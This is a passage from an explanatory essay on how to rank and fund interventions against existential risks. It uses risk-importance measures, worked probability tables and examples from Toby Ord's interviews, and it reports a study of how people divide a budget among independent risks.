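P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its lowest achievable level)

where X is an existential catastrophe. The formula describes what would happen if someone changed F, which can differ from what an observer would infer on learning that F was low.

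The lowest achievable level can greatly change the estimated benefit. In the war example, eliminating S would lower the total risk by 3.8 points, but if the best possible diplomacy could only lower the probability of war from 20% to 15%, the total risk would fall by 0.9 points. Rausand describes the same adjustment for machines, called credible improvement potential, which compares the present component with the best available one instead of a perfect one.

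In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord applied a simpler version of his measure to great-power war. He guessed that ruling out such a war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war would contribute roughly 1.7 percentage points. He guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, would contribute between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He suggested that even moderate warming might strain governments and international institutions enough to raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth.

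These guesses date from 2020, and a factor's contribution changes with its present level. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord later judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to conflict. If so, great-power tension is now higher, and reducing it to the same low level would lower existential risk by more than it would have in 2020.

The measure expresses both risks and risk factors in percentage points of total risk, so they can be compared directly. But adding the contributions can count the same risk twice, because how much risk an intervention removes depends on what people have already done. In the war example, the shares of risk removed by eliminating each of S, A, B and C add up to 174%. Eliminating war removes 79% of the risk, and eliminating A afterward removes nothing more, because A matters only in a war. In the opposite order, eliminating A removes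 37% and eliminating war then removes another 42%.

Adding contributions can also underestimate their combined effect. Eliminating either A or B alone removes 37% of the risk, and the unrounded figures add up to 75%. Eliminating both removes 79%, because in some futures either failure would have been enough, so stopping only one would not have helped. An analyst evaluating several interventions therefore has to recalculate the total risk with all of them in place.

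### Cost and tractability

Importance measures don't account for the cost of an improvement. PTC gives the example of a turbine blade and a rubber O-ring seal. Redesigning the blade for a slight gain in reliability is likely to cost much more than buying a better seal. The first improvements to a component also tend to be cheaper than later ones. PTC therefore advises engineers to treat importance measures as guides, not rules.

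An analyst can include cost by multiplying a node's Birnbaum importance by the change in probability that a given budget would buy. Suppose each of these programs costs $100 million:

| Program | Effect on its node | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy to prevent war | S falls from 20% to 19.5% | 0.09 points |
| Stronger nuclear restraint | A falls from 10% to 8% | 0.36 points |
| Protection against the unrelated disaster | C falls from 1% to 0.6% | 0.38 points |

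Diplomacy achieves the least here, even though war accounts for by far the largest share of the risk. To match the program on nuclear restraint, it would have to lower the probability of war by 1.9 points instead of half a point. Eliminating war (S) would remove about 2.1 times as much risk as eliminating A, so work on A is better value if the same money removes a fraction of A more than 2.1 times as large as the fraction of S it would remove. In the table, the fraction is eight times as large, at 20% of A compared with 2.5% of S.

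The result changes if war feeds many more pathways, say ten, each with its own 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The same diplomacy would then lower the total risk by 0.32 points, but the program on nuclear restraint would lower it by only 0.15, because a war would probably still cause a catastrophe by some other route. The case for working on a shared node is strongest when the node has many effects that no single remedy can stop.

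### Broad and targeted interventions

A broad intervention, such as easing tension between China and the United States, acts on a factor behind many risks. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is a targeted intervention because it blocks one step toward a particular catastrophe.

Broad interventions can help against dangers that nobody has identified. In the model of great-power conflict, more than 99% of the risk came from weapons not yet invented. Nobody can design a safeguard against those weapons today, but preventing the war would make their use less likely. Small effects on every risk can also add up. If the total risk is one in six, lowering every risk by 1% of its present value would lower the total by about 0.17 percentage points. That is about 17 times the reduction from eliminating the risk from supervolcanoes, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century.

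In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord complained that people concerned about existential risk tend to admire work on asteroids and overlook work on peace, though he thinks great-power war contributes far more risk. Yet he called the idea of risk factors "dangerous". Better education, for instance, might lower existential risk, but people already value it for other reasons and spend heavily on it. If everyone worried about extinction went into education, nobody would be left to work on the specific dangers that almost no one else studies.

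Extra money usually achieves less in a field where others have already spent a lot. Suppose each doubling of spending removes 5% of a problem. Adding $10 million to a $10 million field that works on a 0.5-point risk would lower total risk by 0.025 points. Adding it to a $10 billion field that works on a 1.7-point factor would lower total risk by about 0.0001 points, roughly 200 times less. A field may contain neglected projects that do far better than this average, so a donor should examine the project as well as the field's total spending.

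Climate change illustrates the difficulty. A listener suggested to the podcast that public enthusiasm had created a rare chance to pass major policies. Ord accepted that such opportunities could matter a great deal, but he pointed out that if the problem had become very tractable, the millions of people already working on it might solve it without help. If governments resisted despite mass protests, one more protester would probably achieve little. He recommended research on extreme warming, a neglected question within a crowded field. Such research is a targeted intervention on a broad factor.

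Another objection to broad work is that the causal evidence for it is weak. A program might improve education without improving governments' decisions about dangerous technology, and better decisions might not measurably lower the risk of extinction. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, worried that people could use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever cause they already liked, since almost any social problem has some plausible link to catastrophe.

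The evidence for targeted work can also be weak. Jackson and colleagues find that most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without assigning probabilities, which makes it hard to rank the remedies. But researchers can often test whether a targeted measure performs its immediate task, such as detecting a dangerous DNA sequence, while it is much harder to test whether diplomacy has prevented a war.

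Good evidence does not guarantee political support, even for a targeted measure. Ord thought advocates of asteroid tracking were partly lucky, because a comet hit Jupiter and left a mark about the size of the Earth, and two popular films about impacts followed. He was not optimistic that efforts to reduce other existential risks would win support so easily.

### Interventions that raise another risk

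Some interventions reduce one risk and increase another. The surveillance that Liu and colleagues considered, for example, could make an engineered pandemic less likely but tyranny and nuclear war more likely. Suppose a global surveillance system would have these effects on the probability of existential catastrophe from each source:

| Source of catastrophe | Without surveillance | With surveillance |
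|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Permanent tyranny | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Approximate total | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The system lowers the total risk slightly. If it reduced the pandemic risk only to 2%, the total would rise to 4.8%. No existing evidence could reliably distinguish these two cases, so considering only pandemics would make the decision look much easier than it is.

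A single importance score would also hide how much good and harm surveillance does. The standard measures suit a coherent system, in which a component's failure never makes the whole system safer. Rausand notes that risk achievement worth is always at least 1 in such a system. Surveillance does not meet this condition, because its absence makes some catastrophes more likely and others less likely. Its net effect of 0.2 points is the difference between a 1.5-point benefit and a 1.3-point harm.

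If independent courts and strict limits on the data reduced the added risk of tyranny from 1 percentage point to 0.3, the total would fall to 3.6%. Checking DNA orders might provide part of the same benefit as reading everyone's messages while revealing much less about political opponents. The safest option may be to monitor the few materials needed for an attack instead of the whole population.

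People sometimes object to a safeguard because it might encourage recklessness. Better shelters, for example, could make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Suppose shelters lowered the chance that such a war would end humanity from 5% to 3%. They would increase the overall risk of extinction from nuclear war only if they made war more than two-thirds more likely. Anyone making this objection therefore needs to estimate how much behavior would change, not just give a reason to expect some change.

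The chance of making things worse matters more when the original risk is tiny. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin mentioned ideas for stopping a supervolcano from erupting, such as building a mountain on top of it. Ord worried that such a project could make matters worse. If the existing risk is one in 10,000, even a perfect remedy removes only that much risk, so a slightly larger chance of causing the same catastrophe would outweigh the benefit.

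### Removing a shared cause or working around it

When two disasters share a cause, people can try to remove it, protect one or both pathways from it, or add a safeguard that does not depend on it. These options can be compared using the Bayesian network example, in which relations between great powers have a 30% chance of breaking down. Disaster X has a 10% chance of happening if they do and a 2% chance if they don't. For disaster Y, the chances are 8% and 1%.

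| Action | At least one disaster | Both disasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 0.25% |
| Remove the shared cause | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| Protect Y from the shared cause | 5.4% | 0.04% |
| Make X and Y independent, with each as likely as before | 7.4% | 0.14% |
| Add a safeguard that shares the weakness | 5.1% | 0.21% |
| Add a safeguard that does not share it | 3.6% | 0.13% |

Protecting Y means keeping its probability at 1% even during a breakdown. For example, governments might agree that their health agencies would keep sharing outbreak data whatever the state of diplomatic relations. This lowers the figures in both columns because Y becomes less likely overall.

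Making X and Y independent without making either less likely is a weaker form of separation. Suppose two laboratories stand on the same floodplain, and one is moved to another floodplain that is equally likely to flood. The two will rarely flood together, which helps if the world could cope with one escaped pathogen but not two. If one escape is enough for a catastrophe, the move slightly increases the risk, because it is now more likely that at least one laboratory will flood. Anyone who recommends separating two systems should therefore say which kind of catastrophe they want to prevent.

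The two safeguards in the table each work half the time on average, and each either works against both disasters or fails against both. The safeguard that shares the weakness fails 85% of the time during a breakdown in relations and 35% of the time otherwise. Because it is most likely to fail when disasters are most common, it lowers the chance that at least one disaster gets through only to 5.1%. The other safeguard fails half the time whether or not relations have broken down, and lowers that chance to 3.6%. An international food reserve might be of the first kind, because governments could refuse to share it. Local stores that each region controls might be closer to the second.

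Removing the shared cause gives the best result in both columns, but only because the table assumes the removal is complete. Each percentage point cut from the probability of a breakdown lowers the chance of at least one disaster by 0.14 points. Diplomacy would have to reduce that probability from 30% to about 4.5% to match the independent safeguard, or to about 17% to match the protection of Y. When people can weaken a shared cause only slightly, working around it may achieve more.

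### Dividing a budget between risks

People may divide a budget badly even when they know every probability. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested this with 2,072 people in the United States, most of whom probably had no expertise in the subject. Each participant played the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk, and divided $100 million among three independent risks. For each risk, participants knew the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would change that chance. Their goal was to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened.

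Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving risk i without any spending, aᵢ the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and vᵢ the fraction of the budget spent on it. The chance of surviving all three risks is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

The best way to divide the budget depends on each risk's ratio sᵢ / aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency". The ratio is low when humanity's chances are poor or when money would help a lot. Spending a fraction vᵢ of the budget on a risk raises its ratio by vᵢ. The director should fund the risk with the lowest ratio until its ratio matches the second lowest, then fund both equally until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out.

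For example, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one risk and a 60% chance of surviving another, and the whole budget would add 20 percentage points to either. Dividing each chance by that gain gives ratios of 0.5 and 3. Spending everything on the first risk raises its ratio only to 1.5, which is still below 3, so the second should get nothing. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 30% × 60%, or 18%. An even split gives 20% × 70%, or 14%.

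Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each of the three gets an equal share. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' divisions averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to the risks that money would reduce the most, but they gave too little weight to the chance of survival. In a simple model fitted to their choices, they responded to the effect of money about 80% as strongly as the best divisions required, and to the chance of survival only 27% as strongly.

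Rewording the problem did not help people divide the money better. One group saw chances of survival instead of chances of disaster, and another also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival. These factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw them failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

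The experiment's simplifications make concentration look better than it often is. Each extra dollar reduced a risk by as much as the one before, while in reality the cheapest opportunities usually run out first. Elga and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the study with policymakers.

The chances of survival were also often extremely low. In one problem, humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three risks. In reply to a forum post about the study, a reader argued that multiplying the survival chances hardly matters when every risk is 10% or less, because the benefit of reducing several risks is close to the sum of the separate reductions. The reader concluded that the director could spend on whichever risk falls by the most percentage points per dollar. Elga largely agreed, but the effect grows as the chances of survival get worse. If humanity has an 80% chance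 of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the 80% slightly is worth about 24% more than raising the 99% by the same amount.

Ord estimates the total risk at one in six, and on that estimate the reply is mostly right. If the risks are independent, eliminating all the others would make work on the remaining one at most 20% more valuable. Differences in cost and tractability can easily be larger than that, so dividing money too evenly could be a much bigger mistake than ignoring the chance of survival. When all the chances of survival are high, the ratio sᵢ / aᵢ depends almost entirely on how much the money would reduce each risk. Unless returns diminish, the whole budget should go to the risk that money reduces the most.

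Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labeled with its estimated reduction in total risk, instead of asking them to compare interventions one by one. They have not tested whether this leads to better choices, but the method would suit interventions on shared causes, which the experiment did not include. An analyst who recalculated the total for each budget would avoid counting the same reduction twice, and could include a program that lowers several risks at once.
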